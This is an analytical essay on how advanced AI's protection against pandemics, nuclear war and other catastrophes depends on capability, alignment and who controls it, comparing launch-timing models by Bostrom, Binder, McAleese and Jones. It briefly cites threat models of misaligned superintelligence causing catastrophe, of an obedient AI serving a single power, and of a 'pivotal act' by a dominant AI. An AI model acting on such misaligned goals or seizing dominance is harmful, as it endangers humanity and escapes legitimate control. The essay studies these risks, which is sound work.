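# How AI's protection against other catastrophes depends on alignment and on who controls it

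## What it means for AI to protect against other catastrophes

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be dangerous, but it may also reduce other dangers. A sufficiently capable system might design a vaccine against an engineered virus in days, or help hostile governments avoid a nuclear war. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that one way a pause in AI development could do harm is by leaving the world exposed for longer to risks, some of them unrelated to AI, that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce.

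The dangers that matter most in this debate are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The protective value of advanced AI is how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophes from sources other than AI. Writers have claimed for more than twenty years that this value is large, though early versions of the claim dealt mainly with nanotechnology.

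### The order-of-arrival argument

Around 2000, several writers on the far future worried about nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build objects atom by atom. Someone might use it to make tiny self-replicating devices that would destroy the biosphere before anyone had a defence. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, doubted that governments could enforce a complete ban. He recommended influencing the order of inventions instead, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that reduce other hazards. He wanted to speed up superintelligence because it could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence against them. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

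A year later Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed this into an argument about which technology should come first. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. If it is feasible, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk regardless. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can reduce or remove the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people face its risks without that help and, if they survive, still face the risks of superintelligence. He concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

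Eliezer Yudkowsky also favoured developing AI before nanotechnology in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that AI would help with the risks of nanotechnology if it was "Friendly", his word for AI with stable and benevolent goals. He thought nanotechnology would not help with the risks of AI, because very powerful nanocomputers would make AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. He doubted the usual plan of developing shields before weapons, since attack tends to need less sophistication than defence. Guns came centuries before bullet-proof vests, and no shield can yet deflect a nuclear explosion. His general rule was that humanity should confront AI before any technology that carries a catastrophic risk and makes AI neither easier nor harder.

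Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe no matter when it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk if people face it alone but only 1% if a friendly superintelligence helps them.

| Order | Risk from superintelligence | Risk from nanotechnology | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 20% | 10% | 72% |
| Superintelligence first | 20% | 1% | 79% |
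| Nanotechnology first, with AI safety improving meanwhile | 10% | 10% | 81% |

The top two rows show the argument as Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave it. The bottom row drops their premise that the risk from superintelligence stays the same whichever technology comes first. If researchers use the extra time to bring that risk below about 12%, waiting becomes the better option.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both knew of exceptions. Bostrom noted in 2002 that nanotechnology would make it much easier to "upload" a human brain (copy its structure into a computer), and that some people might think this a safer way to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that enhancing human intelligence would make Friendly AI easier, though he doubted that anyone could achieve such enhancement in time. In his 2003 conclusion, Bostrom called for both care and speed but did not settle how much delay a given amount of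 care is worth.

### State risk, transition risk and yearly hazards

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a medical example to distinguish the two kinds of danger in this trade-off. A patient with advanced heart disease can have bypass surgery or leave the condition untreated. Untreated, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up over time. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but a patient who survives it can expect many more years. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon is likely to be available soon, but otherwise it only prolongs the daily risk.

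Living with the disease carries a state risk, which accumulates for as long as someone stays in a vulnerable condition. The operation carries a transition risk, a one-off risk from moving to a new condition. (Bostrom called this a "step risk" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.) For humanity, the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic or nuclear war is a state risk, and deploying superintelligence is a transition risk.

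Quoting a state risk by the year can make it look smaller than it is. Suppose that before anyone deploys advanced AI, the background hazard (the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from sources other than advanced AI) is 0.1%. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a hundred years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the risk over a century is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because a catastrophe can only happen to a world that has survived until then. For a constant yearly hazard h, the risk over n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. At 0.1% a year, the risk passes 60% within a thousand years.

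Yudkowsky made the same point by imagining people who do not age. If everyone kept the death rate of a 15-year-old for ever, nobody would be immortal, since accidents would eventually kill each person. He argued that humanity is in the same position. To last a million years, it must reduce each risk to nearly zero, and he did not expect human institutions to be competent enough to do that unaided. He is right about how low the risk must be, since a 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a total hazard of about one in ten million a year. But a species that eventually needs a very low hazard can still accept a higher one for some decades if it uses them well, so this standard does not imply that humanity must hurry.

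The protection lost by delaying advanced AI depends on the yearly probability of existential catastrophe before deployment and on the residual hazard, which is the yearly probability that remains afterwards. If deployment succeeds and lowers the hazard from 0.1% to 0.02%, the risk over the following century falls from 9.5% to about 2%, a protective value of about 7.5 percentage points. Delaying deployment by ten years then gives up about 0.8 of a point, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the transition risk by more than that. If the AI would not have lowered the hazard at all, the delay gives up no protection. Formal models of AI timing work out this trade-off more carefully, and a model's protective parameter is the number or assumption that represents protective value.

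Much therefore depends on the size of the background hazard, and Bostrom's emphasis on this has shifted. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion post on his 2014 book, by then he considered the state risks of the world before AI low compared with the step risk from AI, so he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. That view is much more cautious than "as soon as possible". In the 2026 paper, he expects the existential risk from other sources to grow as new technologies appear, which would make waiting more dangerous than if the hazard stayed constant.

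The 2026 paper's calculations, however, use a different hazard. Bostrom counts the deaths of people now alive, about 170,000 a day, most of them from age-related and other medical causes. He starts from an average of 40 remaining years of life, which implies a mortality of 2.5% a year, twenty-five times the background hazard in the example above. His case for launching early rests mainly on what superintelligence could do for medicine, so his waiting times don't carry over to pandemics and nuclear war.

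### Three conditions for protection

AI will protect us from other catastrophes only if it is capable enough to do so, it is aligned, and the people who control it use it to protect everyone.

Early writers granted the condition of capability most readily, because they were writing about superintelligence. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it was hard to think of a problem a superintelligence could not at least help solve. But weaker systems could raise the background hazard before any superintelligence could reduce it. In the 2026 paper, he warns that AI just short of human-level generality might spread the ability to make bioweapons, make vast swarms of autonomous drones possible, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to set off a major war. Medical benefits would come more slowly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach large numbers of people. He thinks that if mortality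 changes sharply around that time, it will more likely rise than fall.

Writers use "alignment" for different things. Here, aligned AI means AI that reliably does what its legitimate controllers intend. A misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop any pandemic but have no goal that would lead it to do so, or it might cause a catastrophe itself. In 2003, Bostrom gave the example of a system that turns the earth into paperclip factories because its designers made a mistake in its goals. He also argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly, since an agent that cares about a goal has reason not to turn itself into one that doesn't. If he is right, the protection would last. But he made this argument for systems with a definite and explicit goal structure, whereas today's leading AI developers build neural networks, which Yudkowsky complained in 2008 were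 opaque to their users.

An AI can be capable and obedient and still leave most people unprotected. Suppose a government asks its AI for a vaccine against an engineered virus, and the AI designs one that works. The government vaccinates its own citizens, keeps the formula secret and refuses to supply other countries. People abroad are no safer than before, and they may be in more danger, because that government now has less to fear from a release of the virus.

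In 2003, Bostrom warned that developers might give a superintelligence the limited goal of serving a small group, such as its creators or those who commissioned it, and he counted this as a failure to make the machine "philanthropic". He also listed weapons capable of safely disarming a nuclear power among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop. Such weapons could end the threat of nuclear war, but they could also let one state dictate terms to every other.

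A philanthropic superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, thus meets the condition about use by definition, but an AI aligned with its controllers does not necessarily meet it. Someone who combines the benefits described in the early papers with the probability of success from current work on making AI follow instructions is joining two different claims, and assuming without saying so that whoever gives the instructions wants to protect everybody.

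### Who directs the AI

Whether the condition about use is met depends on the control structure, meaning who directs the most capable AI systems. That could be one company, one state, a coalition or many rivals.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition covers world governments, whether democratic or dictatorial, but also a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. A singleton may contain many different people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal state does. Every singleton has the ability to solve global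 coordination problems, such as arms races, but it may not use that ability well. Bostrom said that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

In a multipolar outcome, several independent actors hold comparably powerful AI. Yudkowsky wrote that protection would work in such a world only if no single AI could do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could defend humanity against a few hostile ones. He thought it more likely that the first AI to pass some threshold of ability would decide the outcome for everyone, though he admitted that he had no precise calculation. Whether lasting protection needs a singleton is a separate dispute.

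Control and alignment can vary independently. A singleton's AI may obey its rulers or have escaped their control, and the rivals in a multipolar world may each have an obedient AI. An estimate of protective value therefore needs a probability for each condition. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that AI becomes capable enough, a 70% chance that it is then aligned, and a 50% chance that its controllers then use it to protect everyone. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. If every failure left the background hazard unchanged, the 7.5 percentage points of protection in the earlier example would shrink to about 2.4.

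The hazard that remains after a failure will depend on the kind of failure. An AI that is too weak to help might leave the hazard unchanged, but a misaligned one could do far more harm than the protection would have prevented. An AI that serves a single state might still partly protect outsiders, for instance by stopping an epidemic before it crosses the border. The expected benefit therefore depends on how likely each condition is to hold and how much hazard remains under each kind of failure.

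## How models of AI timing build in the assumption of alignment

Writers who model the timing of advanced AI usually combine capability, alignment and use into one probability of success, and assume that success brings protection. Their estimates of how much AI risk is worth accepting range from about 1% to 97%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what they count as protection.

### Permanent safety as the prize

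In his 2026 paper, Bostrom cites as a forerunner a minimalist model that Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model, humanity faces a background hazard of m per year and can build a superintelligence whenever it chooses. S(t) is the probability that humanity survives to year t without one, and p(t) is the probability that a superintelligence built in year t is aligned. If it is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential, which Binder calls a "win-state"; otherwise, humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to maximize the probability of the win-state.

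The chance of winning by launching in year t is S(t)p(t). Survival shrinks at the rate m, so S′ = −mS, and the slope of the product is S(p′ − mp). Waiting helps for as long as p′ is greater than mp. The best time to launch comes when

p′/p = m,

which is when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of alignment has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

To get a number out of this, Binder supposes that safety research makes the transition risk fall exponentially at a rate a. If the risk now stands at q, another year of research removes about aq of it. The same year costs m(1 − q), since a pandemic or a war can only take away a win that would otherwise have happened. These are equal when

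q = m/(m + a).

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, the acceptable transition risk q is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Humanity should wait until the risk falls to that level and then launch. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about 39 years. The background hazard adds up to almost 4% over that time, but the chance of winning rises from 50% to about 95%. If safety progress were only 1% a year, the acceptable risk would be about 9%, because each year of waiting would reduce the risk by less.

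Binder also points out that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, it is eventually right to launch, however dangerous the AI is. Such a hazard will end humanity sooner or later, so launching an AI that has any chance of removing the hazard is better than waiting forever.

In this model, launching an aligned AI permanently reduces the hazard from m to zero, and alignment is the only condition. The model includes no companies or governments, so nobody has to choose whether to use the AI for everyone's benefit. Binder says he ignores differences in value between win-states, so a free world and a mild dictatorship would count the same if both were wins.

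More broadly, p(t) could mean the chance that everything a good future needs will go right, including who controls AI. But then a can't be the speed of alignment research alone, because a better technique for making AI follow instructions does not improve the people giving them. The 1% figure would require a rate of progress on the whole problem, which can't be obtained from estimates of progress on alignment.

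### Adding up the other risks

Binder assumes that aligned superintelligence ends all other existential risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues for this assumption. An aligned superintelligence is by definition not a source of existential risk, and its superintelligence would make it powerful enough to eliminate every remaining risk. Total risk would therefore stop growing soon after a superintelligence is launched, either because a catastrophe had happened or because the AI could prevent all later ones.

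The argument shows at most that the AI could provide protection. To conclude that it would, we must also assume that "aligned" means pursuing the good of humanity, not just obeying legitimate controllers.

McAleese's claims about particular dangers are also weaker. He suggests that an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes by devising new technology or spreading civilisation into space. He writes only that its intelligence and power would probably improve humanity's chances of surviving dangerous new inventions. He adds that if synthetic biology one day lets anyone cause a catastrophe, preventing it might take universal surveillance or much better global coordination. An AI could help with either, but somebody would have to run the surveillance, and states would have to agree to coordinate.

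McAleese takes his numbers for the other risks from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together, and at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. McAleese adds 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Together, these state risks come to about 0.003% a year.

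He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain, but one point a year is about 300 times the yearly state risk, so even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, the reduction would still be much larger than the state risk. He concludes that if state risks were the only alternative danger, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk from them.

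The case for hurrying therefore has to depend on the transition risks of other new technologies. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and chances of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 for two other categories of human-made risk. Treating these as independent, McAleese gets a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He infers that bringing superintelligence forward might reduce total risk if the other risks are larger than AI risk or growing, and that delay would reduce it if they are low or shrinking.

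However, comparing 10% with 8% is a poor test. McAleese gives a better one earlier in the same paper: whether a year of delay adds more risk from other sources than it removes from AI. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% adds less than 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, while alignment research removes one point a year. Even if the whole 8% fell within a single decade, delay would still slightly reduce total risk during that decade. By his figures, the best policy is to keep waiting until alignment research slows to well below that rate. This would hold even if the total risks from AI and from everything else were equal.

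McAleese's paper does consider who might control a superintelligence. He worries that as computer hardware gets cheaper, more organisations will be able to build one, and that small teams may race each other and neglect safety. He would prefer a large, well-funded team to build the first. If it were aligned, it could become a singleton or carry out a "pivotal act" (a step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI), and the risk from later unaligned systems would probably be low. His protection against rival AIs therefore relies on the first one gaining a dominant position, but his risk calculation does not include what its owners might do with that position.

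### Protection measured in years of life

Bostrom's 2026 paper models protection as a drop in the yearly death rate of people now alive. Before launch the rate is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch it falls to m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Someone whose yearly risk of dying stays at m can expect to live another 1/m years, so a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400.

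Suppose the choice is between launching now and never launching, and that launching kills everyone at once with probability x. Expected remaining life is (1 − x)/m₁ with a launch and 1/m₀ without one. Bostrom gives each year a weight for its quality, q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Launching is better if

(1 − x)q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, or x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

If life is equally good before and after launch, the cut-off is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life is twice as good after launch, the cut-off is between 98% and 99%.

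Most of this comes from the assumption about lifespan. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to life expectancy, and there the same formula gives a cut-off of 33%.

The 97% is also an answer to a now-or-never question, and he gets much lower figures once waiting is possible. He supposes that the risk of catastrophe at launch declines at a steady rate r as safety work advances. Expected life then consists of the years people live before the launch plus, for those who are still alive, the chance of success times 1/m₁. Setting the slope of this sum to zero gives the risk at which it is best to launch:

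(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If m₁ were zero, this formula would be Binder's m/(m + a). The two models have almost the same structure and differ mainly in which harm from waiting they include. With safety progress of 10% a year, Binder's background hazard of 0.1% gives an acceptable risk of 1%, and Bostrom's mortality of 2.5% gives about 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 39 years with Binder's figure and a little over nine with Bostrom's.

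Bostrom gives catastrophes more weight in his prose than in his equations. He writes that aligned superintelligence could do much for "collective safety against global threats" by advising on world-scale decisions, helping to avoid war and countering new bioweapons. Suppose superintelligence did nothing for medicine and only cut the background hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.02%. Total mortality would fall from 2.5% a year to 2.42%, and the now-or-never cut-off would be about 3% instead of 97%.

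Protection against other catastrophes also matters once people live very long lives. Bostrom's m₁, an annual mortality of 0.07% from all causes, is only possible if existential catastrophes contribute less than that, so he implicitly assumes a fairly safe world. If the background hazard stayed at 0.1% a year and were added to m₁, life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 580 years instead of 1,400. This would change his cut-off only slightly, since 580 years compared with 40 still gives 93%.

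Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. He leaves for later work the impersonal standpoint, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, but notes that an earlier paper of his found that even very long delays can be best from that standpoint if they lower existential risk. Someone who cares about future generations therefore cannot use the 97% and would do better to start from Binder's model.

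Bostrom writes that aligned superintelligence keeps people safe, but his equations count every launch that does not kill everyone as a success that brings 1,400 years of life. He thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans, and suggests that the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be as high as 100%. But that requires the survivors of a misaligned launch to live long and well, and he does not model what would happen to them.

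Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might gain more than other people, and that those who take part in a successful launch might win outsized profits and glory, but he explicitly leaves such questions of control outside his scope. The later versions of his model also leave them out. In one version, developers test a system repeatedly before deciding whether to launch it, starting with no idea whether its risk of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or something in between. They learn about the system from these tests, but not about who will direct it. Bostrom does remark that testing is only useful if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

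### Growth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. He begins with a model in which AI gives no protection against other catastrophes. The AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of ending humanity, and society decides how long to run it. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth is worth more than the lives put at risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Society should stop once growth has raised that ratio to ten, the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk.

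How long it is best to run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, extra consumption keeps much of its value, and it is best to run the AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. When γ is 2, there is a ceiling on how much good consumption can do a person, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

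In his second model, Jones adds longer lives. Society makes a single choice whether to adopt the AI. With probability δ everyone dies immediately, and otherwise growth rises from 2% to 10% a year and mortality may fall from 1% to 0.5%. A planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive, now and later, and discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births. For γ = 2, total welfare is proportional to

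7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g),

where m is mortality and g is growth. The 7 is the ceiling on yearly wellbeing, which Jones sets so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

Without AI, welfare is 325. With AI that raises growth but leaves mortality unchanged, it is about 342, so the planner should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If mortality also halves, welfare is about 458 and the tolerable risk rises to 29%. Halving mortality without changing growth would justify a risk of about 26%, so nearly all of the increase is due to longer lives. In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones calls this effect of mortality the surprise in his results.

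Jones's explanation is that mortality and extinction are "in the same units". The ceiling on wellbeing limits the value of extra wealth, so even an AI that made consumption infinite overnight would only raise the tolerable risk from 4.9% to 7.1%. It does not limit the value of extra years of life. The difference grows when Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate. With infinite consumption, the tolerable risk then falls to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because there is more future to lose, but rises to 91% if mortality halves. He illustrates this with a population in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling the length of their lives doubles the number alive at any time, and a planner who adds up wellbeing without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that.

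Like Bostrom, Jones is thinking of medicine, and mentions cures for cancer and heart disease. His second model doesn't include pandemics and nuclear war separately, but they can be added, because a yearly chance that everyone dies has the same effect on total welfare as an equal increase in mortality. If there is a background hazard of 0.1% a year, successful AI reduces it to 0.02%, and ordinary mortality stays at 1%, the tolerable risk is 8.7%, compared with 5.0% if AI leaves the hazard unchanged. Reducing the hazard therefore makes a real difference, but a much smaller one than lengthening lives.

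In Jones's model, AI brings growth and health to the whole population unless it kills everybody. He describes the danger as a superintelligence misaligned with human values. The model leaves out outcomes such as a government keeping the new medicine for its own supporters. Jones does note that the poor have more to gain from growth and so should be more willing than the rich to accept the risk. The decision would therefore depend a good deal on whose preferences counted, but in his model a planner decides for everyone.

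Jones acknowledges another limitation. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, and he accepts that many people would want to treat these differently. Bostrom also allows the risk in his model to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Taken literally, his 97% limit would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people so that the remaining 4% could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that from a government, largely because somebody would be choosing who survived.

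### Whether a simple model can leave control out

| Model | What stands for protection | What it depends on | What it assumes about control | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Background hazard falls to zero for good | Alignment | Humanity acts as one | Launch when the risk is down to about 1% |
| McAleese | All later existential risks end | Alignment | The first AI may dominate, but this is not in the numbers | Delay while research cuts AI risk faster than other risks grow |
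| Bostrom | Mortality falls from 2.5% to 0.07% a year | Nobody dies in the launch | Outside the paper's scope | Launch now rather than never if the risk is below 97% |
| Jones | Mortality falls from 1% to 0.5% a year | Humanity survives adoption | One planner decides, and everyone gains | Tolerable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% |

A defender of these models can say that every model leaves things out, and that a simple one is useful because it isolates a single trade-off. For the question of when to launch, this defence is stronger than it looks. Let c be the chance that whoever controls an aligned AI uses it to protect everyone, and suppose that failure on this point is as bad as extinction. The chance of winning in Binder's model is then S × p × c, and the best time to launch is when

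p′/p + c′/c = m.

If c is constant, c′ is zero and the rule is the one Binder started with. A 50% chance of bad control halves humanity's prospects whenever it launches, and so gives no reason to prefer one date to another. Much the same holds for Bostrom's timing model if bad control just leaves people with the 40 years they already had. (Outcomes with partial protection need more categories than these models have.)

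Who controls AI does affect whether to launch it at all. If there is an even chance that the medical gains in Jones's model never reach the general population, although growth does, the risk worth taking falls from 29% to about 19%. In Bostrom's model, an even chance that ordinary people get none of the extra years lowers the cut-off only from 97% to 94%, because the potential gain of 1,400 years is so large. But if the controllers might cause a catastrophe, both models have to add that risk to the risk of misalignment. With a 20% chance of misalignment and a 15% chance that the controllers of an aligned AI bring about extinction, the total risk is 32%, which is more than Jones's planner would accept even with mortality halved.

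The defence on timing depends on c, the chance of good control, staying constant, and small changes in c can overturn it. If a year's delay raises c from 50% to 51%, the proportional gain is 2%, twenty times a background hazard of 0.1%. The delay is then worthwhile even if alignment research makes no progress. If the delay instead lowers c to 49%, it is worthwhile only if the chance of alignment grows by more than about 2.1% of its current value.

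There is good reason to expect such changes. Bostrom concedes that who launches superintelligence, and how, "may be correlated in various ways" with when it is launched. McAleese expects cheaper hardware to let more organisations build superintelligence over time, which would change who controls it even if nobody wanted that. Politics could change control faster, since a single election or coup can change who commands a state's AI.

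Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the standard result in investment theory that someone facing great uncertainty should usually wait. The United States and China are speeding up AI development instead, although both acknowledge that misaligned AI could bring a global catastrophe. Tan explains this by modelling their race as a pre-emption game, in which each side stands to gain by moving before the other and the risk of catastrophe arises within the game itself. In such a model, rivalry determines the launch date, rather than a planner choosing it on humanity's behalf.

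## Dividing the outcomes by alignment and by who holds control

A single probability of successful alignment doesn't distinguish between outcomes in which AI protects against other catastrophes to different degrees. If rival states each have obedient AI and use it to arm against one another, alignment has succeeded, but the risk of war may be as high as before. The risk may fall almost to zero if the same states instead use AI to keep an agreement. A model can separate these cases by giving each outcome its own probability and residual hazard.

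### A hazard for each outcome

Each possible outcome j has a probability qⱼ, a residual annual hazard hⱼ from all sources, and a value vⱼ for each year that humanity survives in it.

As with the death rates in Bostrom's model, a constant yearly hazard hⱼ gives an expected survival time of 1/hⱼ years. Across all the outcomes,

expected survival time = sum of qⱼ/hⱼ

expected value = sum of qⱼvⱼ/hⱼ.

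This construction and the inputs below are illustrative and come from no published source. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so that humanity can expect 1,000 more years without advanced AI. With advanced AI there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Residual hazard per year | Expected survival in that outcome | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 10% | Immediate extinction | 0 years | 0 years |
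| Aligned and well coordinated | 30% | 0.001% | 100,000 years | 30,000 years |
| Aligned, with rivals | 40% | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 400 years |
| Aligned, under one power | 20% | 0.01% | 10,000 years | 2,000 years |

The total is 32,400 years. The well-coordinated outcome has a 30% chance but accounts for 93% of the expected years. If its hazard were 0.002% instead of 0.001%, the total would fall to 17,400 years, whereas halving the hazard among rivals would add only 400. Nobody can estimate a yearly hazard to a thousandth of a percentage point, or know that it will stay the same for 100,000 years, so the total is not a forecast. But the example suggests that someone who cares about the very long run should worry most about the chance of reaching the safest outcome.

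Averaging the hazards into a single protective parameter gives an expected survival time one-seventeenth of the correct figure. Among the worlds that survive the launch, the average hazard is 0.047% a year, which gives about 2,130 years. Multiplying by the 90% chance of surviving the launch leaves about 1,900 years.

In the example, humanity draws an outcome once and then lives with it. Using the average is wrong because it amounts to assuming that humanity draws a new outcome every year, so that even a well-coordinated world would keep facing the dangers of a world of rivals. Dangerous worlds tend to end early, so safe worlds make up a growing share of those that survive. The average hazard among surviving worlds falls from 0.047% just after launch to about 0.027% a thousand years later.

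AI makes survival less likely over a short period. The chance of surviving the next 50 years is 87.9% with AI and 95.1% without it, because the 10% risk of extinction comes all at once and the protection builds up slowly. Survival becomes more likely with AI only after about 190 years, and after a thousand years the chances are 62.5% with AI and 36.8% without it. If we leave medicine aside, someone who cares only about people now alive should refuse this gamble, and someone who gives equal weight to all future years should take it.

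No single hazard can represent both of these results. Among worlds that survive the launch, a hazard of 0.0028% a year gives the right expected survival time, but 0.046% a year gives the right chance of surviving 50 years. A modeller who has to use one number should therefore choose it for a particular time horizon.

The values vⱼ matter most when a bad outcome is also stable. If a year under one power is worth half as much as a year in the other outcomes, the expected value falls only from 32,400 to 31,400 good years, because that outcome contributed 2,000. But if one power could reduce the hazard to 0.001%, its outcome would contribute 20,000 years, and halving their value would remove 10,000. If life under that power were worse than no life at all, vⱼ would be negative, and a lower hazard would make the outcome worse by prolonging it.

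### Why Bostrom's cut-off hardly moves

Bostrom's cut-off, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching, falls only from 97% to 94% if half of all successful launches bring no extra years. More generally, if a share s of successful launches bring the full 1,400 years and the rest leave people with the 40 they already had, launching is better when the risk x satisfies

x < 1 − 40/(1,400s + 40(1 − s)).

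If s is one half, a successful launch still gives 720 years on average.

If success brings 1,400 years, one success in 35 launches is enough to match 40 years of ordinary life, but if it brings 720, one in 18 is needed. The minimum acceptable chance of success almost doubles, from 2.9% to 5.6%, while the maximum acceptable risk of failure falls only from 97.1% to 94.4%.

How badly things go in the other half of cases also makes little difference. If the controllers killed everyone, a successful launch would be worth 700 years on average instead of 720, and the cut-off would still be about 94%. The cut-off drops a long way only if good control is rare. It is 77% if one successful launch in ten brings the long lives, and 25% if one in a hundred does. Control also matters more when the medical gains are modest. In Bostrom's case where superintelligence adds 20 years, an even chance of getting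 none of those years lowers the cut-off from 33% to 20%.

These figures assume that everyone shares the same fate. Suppose instead that one state, with 5% of the world's people, is certain to keep the new medicine for its own citizens. The average person can then expect 108 years after a successful launch, and the cut-off is 63%. But the state's citizens should accept a risk of up to 97%, while everyone else should accept none, since they gain nothing. An average over people can therefore mislead, just as an average over hazards can. The people with the most to gain may also be the ones who decide whether to launch.

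### Alignment and good control may depend on each other

The chance of getting both alignment and good control is the chance of alignment multiplied by the chance of good control *given* alignment. If alignment has a 70% chance and good control has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 35% only if the two are independent. Otherwise, the chance of good control given alignment is higher or lower than 50%, and the chance of both is higher or lower than 35%.

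Suppose there is an even chance that states race each other to build advanced AI. If they race, the chance of alignment is 50% and the chance of good control is 20%. If they don't, the chances are 90% and 80%. The averages are still 70% and 50%, but the chance of getting both rises from 35% to 41%, and the chance of getting neither rises from 15% to 21%.

There is good reason to think a race would harm both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points to the common view that safety research is progressing much more slowly than AI capabilities, and that most current alignment techniques will work only up to a limited level of capability. Cutting safety work would make a solution less likely. The paper adds that reckless development could lock in certain values, so that even if the world avoided every other catastrophe, it would be permanently worse than it might have been.

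Fear of a shared disaster may not be enough to stop the race. In Tan's model of the US–Chinese race, the catastrophe would hit every player, so a player faces the same expected loss whoever deploys first, and that loss cancels out when it decides when to deploy. Suppose deploying first is worth W to a state, coming second is worth F, and whoever deploys brings an expected loss of D on everyone. The state compares W − D with F − D, and the difference is W − F however large D is.

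This result holds only if the danger is the same whoever wins and somebody is sure to deploy. D no longer cancels if one side would take more care than the other, or if restraint by one side would lead the other to hold back. Whether rivals can make restraint mutual therefore bears on alignment as well as control.

Alignment and good control could also be negatively correlated. A project far ahead of its rivals has time to test its systems, but outsiders may be unable to stop its leaders from using them selfishly. Suppose one clear leader would mean a 90% chance of alignment and a 30% chance of good control, while close rivals would mean chances of 50% and 70%. If each situation is equally likely, the averages are again 70% and 50%, but the chance of both is now 31%. Success at alignment can also make control worse, because an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a would-be dictator than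 one that doesn't.

If we know only that alignment has a 70% chance and good control a 50% chance, the chance of both could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. In the four-outcome example, each percentage point of probability on the well-coordinated outcome is worth 1,000 expected years, so assuming independence could cause a very large error. It is better to estimate the probability of each combined outcome directly.

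### Counting each catastrophe once

Suppose terrorists use an obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone. One researcher might count this as a catastrophe caused by AI, and another as a pandemic that AI failed to prevent. Both classifications are reasonable, but adding the two researchers' estimates counts the same deaths twice. If the risk over a century is 10% from AI and 5% from pandemics and war, and both figures include the same 3 percentage points from AI-assisted pandemics, the total is about 12%, not 15%.

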